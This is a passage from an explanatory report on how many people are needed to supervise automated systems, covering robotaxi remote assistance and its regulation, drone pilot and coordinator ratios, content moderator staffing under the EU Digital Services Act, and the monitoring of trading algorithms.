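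In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, which may show how many involved a wrong answer from an assistant and how many came from the software alone. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

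The NTSB's account of the January case is still preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, which would be in 2027 or early 2028.

### Rules in Germany, China and California

Germany's rules focus on the person's qualifications. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. A 2022 ordinance requires this supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. It does not fix the number of vehicles per supervisor. An engineer may be better at recognising a failing sensor, but answering the question in Austin required looking carefully at a bus and knowing traffic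 law.

China's 2023 guidelines allow at most three driverless taxis per remote safety worker. If Waymo had to meet that ratio for its whole fleet, it would need 1,000 people on duty at any time instead of 70. It would need about 530 if the ratio applied only to the estimated 1,600 cars on the road. Such a cap is easy to check, but it stays the same whether cars request help ten times an hour or once a week.

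California's current regulations require assistants to hold a licence and certification, and require companies to justify how many assistants they use. State law also requires a person with an overview of the fleet to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the company to direct its fleet away from an emergency area within two minutes of receiving an official message.

California came close to adopting a ratio as well. The California Legislature's analysis *SB 1246 (Cortese)* describes a version of Cortese's bill that required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. Another legislative analysis gives the minimum as one for every five. Both versions required remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization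 and impose* criticised the ratio as arbitrary and objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and assistants, although they do very different work.

The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026 without a ratio. From July 2028, the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires companies to employ enough staff to respond immediately to every request for remote support. They must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in their own planning. The duty to respond does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, but it still applies during a power cut that leaves the mobile network running.

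Read literally, the duty to respond immediately requires as many free assistants as there are cars that could call at once. Requests arrive at random, so with fewer assistants some will have to wait. The number required in practice will depend largely on how regulators interpret "immediately" and on how severe an emergency companies must plan for. A company that plans for 50 simultaneous requests will need far fewer assistants than one that plans for another San Francisco blackout.

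According to the official summary of the law, only remote drivers must be in the United States. Waymo can therefore apparently keep its assistants in the Philippines, although the Legislature declared in the same law that people who give vehicles remote input should be in the United States. The dispute over where assistance ends and driving begins therefore has legal consequences. If regulators accepted Koopman's view that telling a car the colour of a traffic light is part of driving, some of Waymo's overseas staff could fall under the rule for remote drivers.

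### Markey's promised bill

No federal standard sets how many remote assistants a company needs or what qualifications they must have. On 31 March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, the delay in their connection to the vehicles, and reporting. The office also published a letter urging NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. By early December there was no public sign that he had introduced the bill.

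Two other federal proposals touch on the same problems. The AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced in January, would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stops. Those figures would show how often cars get stuck, but not how often an assistant helps a car before it stops. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to keep driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first* (2026). To judge whether a company has enough assistants, regulators would still need the figures that all seven companies refused to give Markey.

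## Drone crews and one-to-many drone supervision

A robotaxi that needs help can usually stop and wait, but a drone has to hover, circle or land, and its battery or fuel limits how long it can wait for a decision. Even so, the number of people overseeing each drone varies widely. The US Air Force assigns a full crew to each Reaper, a large armed drone, for as long as it is in the air. Delivery companies let one person supervise many small drones that fly themselves.

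### Crews for a continuous patrol

A Reaper's pilot is an officer who flies the aircraft and commands the mission. A sensor operator, usually an enlisted specialist, works the cameras and guides the weapons. An intelligence coordinator supports them, and a separate crew near the runway handles take-off and landing, because the satellite link from the United States is too slow for that.

The Air Force counts its drone work in patrols, each keeping one aircraft over an area day and night. With ordinary leave and a 40-hour week, about five crews could fill one crew's seats around the clock. In the mid-2010s the Air Force planned for ten, with an emergency minimum of 8.5, because crews also brief, plan missions, train and do administrative work. Even ten may have been too few, since the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Actions Needed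 to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014) that the Air Force had set its crew ratio in 2008 without counting all the tasks its units did, and had then operated below that ratio.

In January 2015 the Daily Beast published an internal memo in which General Herbert Carlisle, the head of Air Combat Command, warned that squadrons were flying 65 patrols with fewer than eight crews for each. That is fewer than 520 crews in total, while the plan called for 650. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that month that drone pilots were working 13 or 14 hours a day, often six days in a row. They flew 900 to 1,100 hours a year, compared with 200 to 300 for pilots of crewed aircraft.

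The shortage made itself worse. The Air Force needed about 300 new drone pilots a year but trained about 180 and was losing about 240. It filled gaps in the squadrons with instructors from its training units, so those units could train fewer new pilots. GAO found that the workload also left pilots little time for their own training and strained their family lives, which gave them more reason to leave.

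Long hours affected alertness too. In 2008, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School surveyed crews of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, after their shift system was changed to reduce fatigue. Fatigue had not clearly improved, and nearly 40% of the crew members reported a moderate to high chance of falling asleep at the controls. The survey relied on the crews' own estimates, but it suggests that rearranging shifts does little when there are too few people to fill them.

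Training limits how fast the Air Force can recover from a shortage of drone pilots. At first the Air Force took them from crewed aircraft. Around 2010 it created a separate career for drone pilots, who learn to fly a light aircraft, practise instrument flying in a simulator and then train on the Reaper with a sensor operator. This training takes about a year, and new graduates still need experience before they can become instructors.

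In 2015 the Air Force cut the number of patrols from 65 to 60. With 520 crews, that alone raises the ratio from 8 to 8.7 crews per patrol. The Air Force also offered pilots bonuses of up to $35,000 a year to stay, and adopted a policy of giving crews regular periods away from combat. By 2019 GAO was reporting better promotion rates for drone pilots. But in *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020), GAO found that the service still had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets, and did not track whether it was gaining enough of them to make the rest policy work.

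Part of this demand comes from the mission. A Reaper crew may follow one person for hours and decide whether to fire, so better autopilots would not free the crew to supervise another aircraft. Delivering packages by drone is a much simpler task.

### One pilot, one aircraft

The basic US rule for small commercial drones is stricter than any ratio in robotaxi regulation. *14 C.F.R. § 107.35* prohibits a person from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 2016 as part of Part 107, its rules for drones under 55 pounds. According to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, the FAA reasoned that a crew member's duties demand real-time concentration. The airline pilots' union supported the limit. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, did not object but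 noted that the FAA could waive it.

A company can therefore apply for a waiver and try to show that its pilots can handle several drones at once. Many delivery companies instead use Part 135, which the FAA wrote for airlines and charter operators that carry people or goods for payment. Drone companies using it need exemptions from requirements that make no sense for a drone. In July 2025, FAA official Tim Beglau told the m:N Working Group (2025) that seven operators were delivering under Part 135. The group brings together regulators, researchers and companies to study how *m* people can supervise *N* aircraft.

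The FAA sets no common ratio of drones to pilots for these companies. It considers whether the person or the software handles emergencies, how the two share information, and how closely someone has to monitor each drone. A company whose drones avoid other aircraft automatically can argue for a higher ratio than one whose pilots must steer around them. Each approval applies to one company's system, so another company cannot simply copy its ratio.

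### What the proposed Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, generally no higher than 400 feet. The rules would replace most individual waivers and exemptions and move responsibility from a licensed pilot to the company.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including regulatory compliance and staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

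Suppose a delivery company flies 60 drones over a city from one control room. Under the proposal, three coordinators might each oversee 20, and one of them would respond if a drone came down in a garden. The supervisor would have to make sure beforehand that the coordinators knew the procedure and could safely oversee 20 drones each. If nobody had trained them for such a landing, the supervisor would be answerable, even if off duty at the time.

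The FAA would drop the certificate because the drone now does most of what a pilot used to do. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation that the industry has come to rely on technology instead of human intervention for safe flight, partly because a drone has nobody on board to take control. Coordinators would give high-level commands, such as returning to base, through a simplified interface, and the drone would determine how to carry them out.

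Under the proposal, companies would train and qualify their own staff. According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), only people the company has qualified and authorised would be allowed to direct flights, and everyone involved would need current training in the rules, the aircraft's limits and flight over people or near airports. Woolpert's *Part 108* adds that the proposal would limit duty time and require rest. The Transportation Security Administration would also vet staff, and could check watchlists, immigration status and criminal records.

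Some companies consider this too weak. The drone company DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot's role and regards "flight coordinator" as a vague title for a safety-critical job. It wants, at minimum, training modelled on an existing rule for operations control specialists, who support air ambulance helicopters from the ground. That rule is a closer model than a pilot's licence, because the specialists also monitor aircraft they are not flying. The certificate that Part 107 requires is also only modest evidence of skill, since applicants take a written test but no flying test.

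Industry groups made a more practical objection to the simplified interface, telling the FAA that it would effectively prevent coordinators from taking manual control (DLA Piper, 2025). Manual control could save a drone whose navigation has failed while its motors and radio still work, but not one that has lost its radio link. A coordinator who has not steered a drone for months might also do worse than the automatic landing system, so a company that kept manual control would have to pay for regular practice.

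By January 2026 the FAA (2025) had received more than a million comments on the proposal. A presidential order had called for a final rule by 1 February 2026, but none appeared. In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December. The final duties and limits may differ from those the FAA proposed.

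### How many drones for each coordinator

The proposal sets no fixed ratio of drones to coordinators. It would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, and the FAA would judge plans for flying several drones case by case. Beglau told the working group that the agency had turned its research into a checklist for such decisions.

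The number of coordinators a company needs would depend on which emergencies the regulator expects it to plan for, as with California's duty to respond immediately to robotaxis. On a calm day, a coordinator with 40 drones may have nothing to do for an hour. But if a sudden squall forces five of them to land in streets and gardens, and each landing takes four minutes of calls and messages, the coordinator has 20 minutes of work and can't deal with the fifth drone for the first 16. If no drone may wait more than four minutes, the company needs three coordinators for such a squall, each handling at most two landings.

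The proposal's fixed numbers limit the size of a company's fleet, not how many drones each coordinator may oversee. With a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, a company could fly up to 100 delivery drones at the same time, or 25 for farming, surveying or public service, according to DRONELIFE (2025). A company with a larger fleet would need an operating certificate, for which the FAA would review its plans more thoroughly and require a safety management system.

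Operators would have to record the time and duration of every flight and the names of the staff assigned to it. An inspector could use these records to work out how many drones each coordinator was overseeing at any moment. Operators would also have to report unplanned landings and losses of control to the FAA. By combining these reports with the staffing records, the agency could test whether such incidents become more common as coordinators take on more drones. Robotaxi companies' secrecy has so far made such a test impossible for cars. The fact sheet does not list staffing among the data that operators must submit, so the FAA would have to request it.

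### Ratios in Europe and New Zealand

European regulators also decide case by case, but their rules still require a pilot or operator in command of each flight. A company submits a risk assessment in a standard format, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, and the regulator sets a limit according to the expected workload, including what happens when something goes wrong. Officials gave the m:N Working Group these examples:

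| Operation | Drones per pilot | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Crop spraying in New Zealand | Up to 3 | Close to the ground, mostly within sight |
| Typical European delivery or inspection | 4 | Limit depends on the approved risk assessment |
| Some European operators | 10 | Beyond the pilot's sight |
| A European light show | 300 | Two pilots for 600 drones, with four observers and a project manager |

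The light show has by far the highest ratio, about 86 drones per person counting everyone on the team, but probably the simplest task. Software plans every movement in advance, the drones stay in one place, and the team can keep people out of the area below. A delivery pilot with four drones has to deal with a different route, customer and local weather for each one.

Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, also told the group that adding a second operator had caused confusion in some operations where roles were unclear. NASA's Langley Research Center addresses this by defining when one person hands an aircraft to another. If a drone develops a fault, its operator passes it to a colleague, who concentrates on it while the operator keeps watching the others. This requires a free colleague, so it works best in a control room with spare staff. The colleague also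 needs time to understand the situation, and a drone with a failing battery may not have that time.

### One commander and more than a hundred robots

The best-known test of a very high ratio of robots to supervisors comes from OFFSET, a programme by the US military research agency DARPA to develop swarms of small robots for urban combat. In its final field exercise, at Fort Campbell, one team's commander directed up to 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and 50 simulated vehicles. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and concluded that one person can supervise more than 100 robots without undue strain.

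The commander gave orders to whole groups of robots, such as to surround a building, and the software assigned individual robots to carry them out. ZME Science compares the task to playing a real-time strategy game. The fan-out formula does not fit such a swarm because it treats each machine as a separate demand on its operator's time. Ten groups of ten robots may take little more attention than ten single robots, as long as the groups work as intended.

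Adams and colleagues report in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, although the commander still completed the missions. According to the university's announcement, these periods of overload lasted only a few minutes at a time. That may be acceptable in an exercise on closed land, but if two delivery drones need help over a busy street during those minutes, someone could get hurt.

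Describing a swarm as controlled by "one person" also leaves out the rest of the team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same programme that had five roles in its field exercises: a commander, who planned the mission and followed its progress; a swarm operator, who gave the swarm its orders; a swarm health engineer; a field operations officer; and field support staff. Teams can divide these jobs differently, and the commander tested in the workload study controlled the swarm. Robots that run on batteries and break down need people to place, charge and recover them, and those people belong in any count of staff per robot.

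### Wing's pilots in a simulator

A later experiment came closer to commercial work. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots from Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, which collaborated on the study. The pilots used Wing's own software to supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas, over a larger area and with more drones than in their normal work.

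Each pilot did two one-hour sessions. In the first, the researchers aimed for 25 to 30 drones in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 bases. In the second, they aimed for 80 to 100 drones from 24 bases. In every session, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two did so at nearly the same time, and finally bad weather arrived. Sensors measured heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, and an algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload on a scale of 0 to 100. Values from 20 to 59 counted as normal, and 60 or more as overload.

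Workload stayed mostly in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the sessions. The pilots' answers to questions about what was happening and what they expected next showed good to very good awareness overall. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

Six people are too few to support that conclusion, because a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance in so small a group. All six also did the session with more drones second, when they already knew the test, so practice could have hidden some of the extra difficulty. The results are better evidence for the narrower claim that tripling the number of drones need not triple the work when the drones handle routine events themselves.

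The kind of emergency also matters. The correct response to the bad weather was to pause the whole system, which takes about as much work for 100 drones as for 25. The researchers designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that pilots should not need to pause anything. None of these events made several drones fail in different ways at once, which is when the number of drones should matter most.

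In one of the harder situations, when two crewed aircraft approached, the pilots' awareness fell even though their estimated workload was at its lowest, according to the summary that Adams presented to the m:N Working Group. A company that monitored only workload would have missed this drop. The crewed aircraft in the simulation all appeared on the pilots' traffic display, but the proposed Part 108 would make some aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to drones, and a coordinator might not see those aircraft on a display.

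One-hour tests also provide little evidence of how well people wait for rare events, when they tend to lose attention. Suppose 100 delivery drones are always in the air and each flight takes ten minutes, so the fleet completes 600 flights an hour. If one flight in 10,000 needs a person to intervene, a coordinator supervising all 100 drones would wait almost 17 hours on average between interventions, or about two full shifts. Testing that job would require many ordinary shifts with unannounced faults, including some that affect several drones at once, and a record of how long each fault went unnoticed. Adams and colleagues plan a second phase that will vary factors they expect to affect performance, such as the size of the area and how crowded it is with drones.

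## Content moderators working alongside automated moderation

A content moderator decides on hundreds of posts in a shift, whereas a drone coordinator may wait hours for a problem. Software selects many of the posts that moderators review, so a platform can change how many moderators it needs by changing a setting in that software.

### From upload to appeal

X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes how the social network, formerly Twitter, divides moderation between software and human moderators. Some programs compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, others look for suspicious words or behaviour, and machine-learning models estimate whether a post breaks a rule. X may let a model act alone if it has been accurate in the past. Otherwise, a moderator checks what the model flags. Moderators also handle user reports.

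In one six-month period, X's software, acting alone, restricted the reach of 38,046 posts in Germany as hateful. Moderators restricted another 14,798, most of them after a user reported them.

A moderator who receives a report of illegal content checks the post first against X's rules and then against local law. Unclear cases go to colleagues for a second or third opinion, then to specialists in policy or law, and finally to the company's lawyers. Users can also appeal, which sends the case back to the moderation team.

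Moderators also test each automated rule before X launches it, by reviewing every item in a sample of what it flags. After the launch, engineers investigate sudden changes in the number of posts the rule catches or in the share of appeals that succeed. X also trains its models on moderators' decisions, so the models can reproduce a mistake that many moderators make.

### How thresholds set the workload

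Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and a model gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The software removes everything above 0.95 and sends posts between 0.7 and 0.95 to moderators. If 8,000 posts fall in that range and a moderator reviews 100 an hour, the work takes 80 hours, or one day for ten people.

To catch more harmful posts, the platform could lower the bottom threshold to 0.5. If the queue then grows to 30,000 posts, the platform needs 38 moderators. Or it could lower the top threshold to 0.9 and let the software remove 3,000 more posts without human review. It would then need almost four fewer moderators, but nobody would look at the harmless posts among those 3,000 unless their writers appealed.

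No threshold for automatically flagging hate speech works well by itself. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested models on 540,000 tweets from September 2022 that native speakers had labelled. Thresholds that caught a large share of the hateful tweets also flagged a great many harmless ones, and stricter thresholds missed much of the hate.

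The models were much better at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Software can therefore put the queue in a useful order, but people still have to read it. On the platform with a million posts a day, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 posts, a day's work for 40 moderators. About half of the hateful posts would still be ranked lower.

### How many moderators platforms report

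TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Two years later it reported 3,738 (Social Media Today), a fall of 41%. Its EU audience grew from about 150 million to 189 million over the same period, so the number of moderators per million users fell from about 42 to 20.

| Period | TikTok moderators for the EU | Violating content removed by software alone |
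|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 | 62% of videos |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 | 80% of videos |
| End of 2024 | 5,807 | – |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 93.8% of all content |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 94.1% of all content |

The video percentages come from TikTok (2024), and Social Media Today reported the headcount for the end of 2024. The cuts seem to have stopped, since TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026.

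The rise in automation is harder to interpret because TikTok changed what it counts. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that TikTok first included comments in its removals in the second half of 2025. Total removals jumped to about 112 million, from 27.8 million in the previous half-year. If software removes nearly all bad comments without a human moderator, the automated share would have risen even if video moderation had not changed.

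TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, and a person was involved in about 6 million (5.9%) of those removals. That is around 14 removals per moderator per working day, so moderators must spend most of their time on other work, such as handling appeals and reviewing posts they decide to leave up. Removal figures do not show how much of each they do.

Other platforms have cut their teams. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today. X reported 2,294 in October 2023, according to the Daily Dot, and 1,275 in a later report.

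### What the Digital Services Act requires

These figures are public because of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report the staff they assign to moderation for each official EU language. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that they must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support.

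The Act contains no staffing minimum. The European Parliament's *Lay-off of TikTok's entire content moderation team in the Netherlands* (2024) is a written question to the European Commission about whether a platform could meet its duties without moderators in the country. Virkkunen (2025) replied in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Act sets no specific rules on moderation resources. Platforms must apply their own rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, and should have qualified staff to ensure fair decisions on complaints. The largest platforms must also reduce the wider risks of their services, and the Commission considers adequate resources important for this.

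A platform can therefore close a national team without automatically breaking the law. To object, the Commission would have to show that moderation had become inadequate, which is harder than showing that the number of moderators had fallen.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

A platform's total number of moderators can rise while the number who know a given language falls. TikTok's total grew by 67 between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, but the number assigned to a language fell from 5,874 to 4,846. The number not assigned to a language, who work on material such as photos and profiles, rose from 413 to 1,508.

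TikTok counts people who moderate content in the EU, whereas X's 1,275 moderators work on cases worldwide. X's figures are also inconsistent, because its table of moderators' tenure adds up to 1,329. The number of moderators with a given language depends on whether secondary languages are included. X lists 15 people with Spanish as their primary language and another 41 with Spanish as a secondary one.

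Since July 2025 all platforms have had to use the same reporting templates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in this format from eight large platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, so a ratio of moderators to users based on that figure would be meaningless.

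The Act also requires platforms to enter each moderation decision in a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million entries, found that software made the vast majority of the decisions. The entries do not include the language of the post, so the database cannot show whether the software makes more mistakes in Estonian than in English.

Even from a reliable headcount, one could infer little about how quickly a platform handles reports. X had 69 moderators with German as their primary language and 67 with French. Germany sent more reports of illegal or harmful speech than France, about 34,000 compared with 25,000. Yet X took a median of 1.1 hours to handle reports from Germany and 5.6 hours to handle those from France.

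### Moderators for each language

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compares the number of moderators and the amount of content in each language. The moderator numbers come from six companies' reports between 2023 and 2024. The content estimates are based on all 375 million tweets from a single day and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos.

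In the EU, about 16 million X users, 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users had no moderator for their national language. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all the official languages, but only a few for some of them. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish.

For the same amount of content, X had 9% as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Arabic and for Spanish. On YouTube, languages widely spoken in the Global South averaged 55% of the English level.

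According to The Media Leader, only German and Bulgarian had more moderators on X relative to the amount of content than English did, and Bulgarian had just one moderator for about 92,000 tweets a day. At 100 tweets an hour, that person could read less than 1% of them. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian for 78 times as much content.

The comparison may undercount Spanish and Portuguese moderators, because companies report their staff for the EU and some may leave out people who moderate posts from Latin America. The share of posts that are harmful also differs by language. In the 2022 tweets, 0.60% of French posts were hateful but only 0.11% of Portuguese ones, so equal staffing per post would not give users equal protection.

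### Calculating coverage for German

The 2026 study goes further and estimates *coverage*, the share of hateful tweets that moderators would get to see. If *M* moderators each review *r* tweets an hour for *h* hours a day, and *k* moderators have to look at each tweet, the team gets through this many tweets a day:

tweets reviewed = M × r × h / k

For German, the calculation runs as follows:

1. X reported 81 German-speaking moderators in October 2023. About 31% of X's manual decisions concerned hate speech, so the model assigns 25 of the 81 to it.
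2. At 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, the 25 moderators can make about 20,000 checks a day.
3. Three moderators check each tweet independently, so they get through about 6,700 tweets.
4. The study's figures imply about 1.3 million original German tweets a day. The moderators can therefore review the 0.5% with the highest scores.
5. That 0.5% contains about 25% of the hateful tweets.

Roughly 3,100 German tweets a day were hateful, so the moderators would see nearly 800 of them, or about one in nine tweets they read.

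Spanish had about ten times as many tweets and a quarter as many moderators. By the same calculation, six people are left for hate speech, and they can review about 1,650 of some 12 million tweets. Coverage is about 1%.

Three checks per tweet is a cautious assumption, because large platforms often leave the decision to a single moderator or to software alone. With one check per tweet, the German team could review 20,000 tweets. But the model overstates capacity by counting every reported moderator as working eight hours a day, 365 days a year. At an average of 34 hours a week, the 25 employees would equal only 15 such moderators and could review about 4,100 tweets with three checks each.

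Judging by the study's cost estimate, X would need about 310 moderators working on hate speech every day to raise German coverage to 80%, about 12 times the 25 used in the calculation. X would have to employ roughly 500 people to do this.

Coverage treats all hateful tweets alike, although many hardly reach anyone. Two thirds received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all engagement in that time. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a queue that put popular tweets first. With the reported number of moderators, it would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hate on average across six languages, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the queue ranks tweets by engagement from their first ten minutes, which has already happened by the time a moderator sees them.

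Both simulations assume that moderators recognise all the hate they see. On Twitter itself, however, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they appeared. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and popular hateful tweets were, if anything, less likely to disappear than obscure ones. Extra moderators would not have helped much if the worst posts never reached the top of their queue.

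### Hiring, training and the pace of work

X recruits moderators with backgrounds in fields such as law, psychology, political science and languages. They take a classroom course and then handle live cases under supervision. Auditors check each newcomer's decisions, and a coach must discuss any mistake with the newcomer on the day of the review. Moderators who fail the training or miss quality targets follow a remedial plan. The report does not give the length of the training or the share of people who fail.

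About a third of X's moderators had been in their current role for less than a year. New moderators may need more help interpreting irony or local politics, and having more of them adds to the work of the senior staff who take difficult cases.

Moderators at large platforms handle 600 to 800 items a day, according to a 2020 report by Paul Barrett that Tonneau and colleagues cite. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves 36 to 48 seconds per item, or 32 to 42 seconds if breaks and training take up an hour. This may be enough for an obvious scam, but a moderator who has to read a whole conversation or look up an unfamiliar slur will fall behind. An average quota can make this problem hard to see, especially when software removes the easy cases and moderators review a harder mix.

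The content can also harm moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement does not show how common these conditions are. X requires its moderators to attend sessions on resilience and on trauma from viewing disturbing material, and gives them access to mental health professionals. It publishes no limit on how many hours moderators spend viewing this material and no data on whether the sessions work.

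Automation can reduce moderators' exposure to disturbing material. When software recognises a known abuse image by its fingerprint, X can remove it before any user reports it, and moderators do not have to view the same image repeatedly. New images still need human judgement, so a platform could track how many disturbing items each moderator sees in a day and rotate people to other queues before they reach a limit.

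### What accuracy figures leave out

X gauges its moderation errors by how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. Many users never appeal when X removes their posts, so these counts miss some wrongful removals. They are also a poor measure of how many harmful posts X wrongly left up.

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. With about 105 million automated removals, the remaining 2.4% would be around 2.5 million mistakes. The figure measures precision, the share of removals that were correct, but it does not measure recall, the share of harmful posts that were removed. If a platform has 1,000 harmful posts and its software removes 100 posts, 98 of them correctly, its precision is 98%, but 902 harmful posts remain.

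The Act lets users challenge moderation decisions before independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. This does not contradict TikTok's figure, because people mostly challenge decisions they think are wrong, but it suggests that contested cases need more careful review than the average removal.

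Individual moderators need a different test, because accuracy can mislead when violations are rare. If 0.25% of posts are hateful, someone who approves everything is right 99.75% of the time. To guard against this, the 2026 study hid four known violations in each batch of 2,500 tweets, and labellers who missed any of them had to redo the batch. Platforms could plant posts in the same way, but more often and across several types of violation.

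### Where people are still needed

Tonneau and colleagues also compared human labels with those of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model flagged most of the hateful tweets, but it also flagged so many non-hateful ones that its precision was very low.

The study does not show whether the model outperforms working moderators, because the researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained labellers as correct, and the model could at best match it. The labellers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions for GPT-5.1 also defined hate more broadly than the platform policy the labellers followed, and included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which may explain some of its apparent false alarms. Newer models given a platform's exact rules and the surrounding conversation could do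 considerably better.

The mistakes of the older, specialised models show which posts are difficult. These models confused crude insults with attacks on a protected group, and flagged people who quoted hate to criticise it. They also struggled with unusual spelling and posts that made sense only in context. They performed especially poorly in non-European languages. A platform that cuts staff because its software works well in German could therefore do real damage where users post in Turkish or Arabic.

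Even if software made better decisions than a hurried moderator, platforms would still need people to find its mistakes. Meta plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its services, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If similar models both remove posts and measure what is left, they may miss the same violations, so people should independently check a random sample of posts.

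Checking for wrongful removals takes relatively little work. A sample of 3,600 removed posts is enough to estimate an error rate of 2.4% to within half a percentage point, and one person can review it in 36 hours. Finding harmful posts that the software missed takes much longer. If one post in 400 is hateful, a moderator has to read about 40,000 random posts to find 100 examples, which takes 400 hours. Doing this every six months in all 24 official EU languages would take about 9,600 hours each round. That would require 11 full-time employees, or 33 if three people checked every post.

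## People who monitor trading algorithms

A person who monitors trading algorithms has no time to look at individual orders, whereas a content moderator has perhaps 40 seconds for each post. In 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. If each trade took a person five seconds to check, the firm would have needed about 7,400 people to keep up.

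Trading firms leave order checking to software. People set the limits it applies, respond to its alerts and decide when to stop an algorithm.

### How software and people divide the work

Suppose an algorithm is meant to buy 50,000 shares in lots of 100, but a fault stops it from counting what it has already bought. A limit on order size would block a single order for 5 million shares but not 50,000 orders for 100 shares each, because each is a normal size. To catch those, the firm needs a limit on the total or a monitor who notices the position growing.

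The monitor has to judge whether the algorithm is faulty or the market is just busy. Stopping a working algorithm can cost the firm money, because it may be left with half of a trade it meant to complete. If the algorithm is faulty, the monitor can use a kill switch, which cancels all unfilled orders. The firm still owns the shares it has already bought, so every second of delay can add to the loss.

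Other employees look for market manipulation, such as placing large orders and quickly cancelling them to mislead other traders. They mostly investigate alerts about trades that have already happened.

### The failure at Knight Capital

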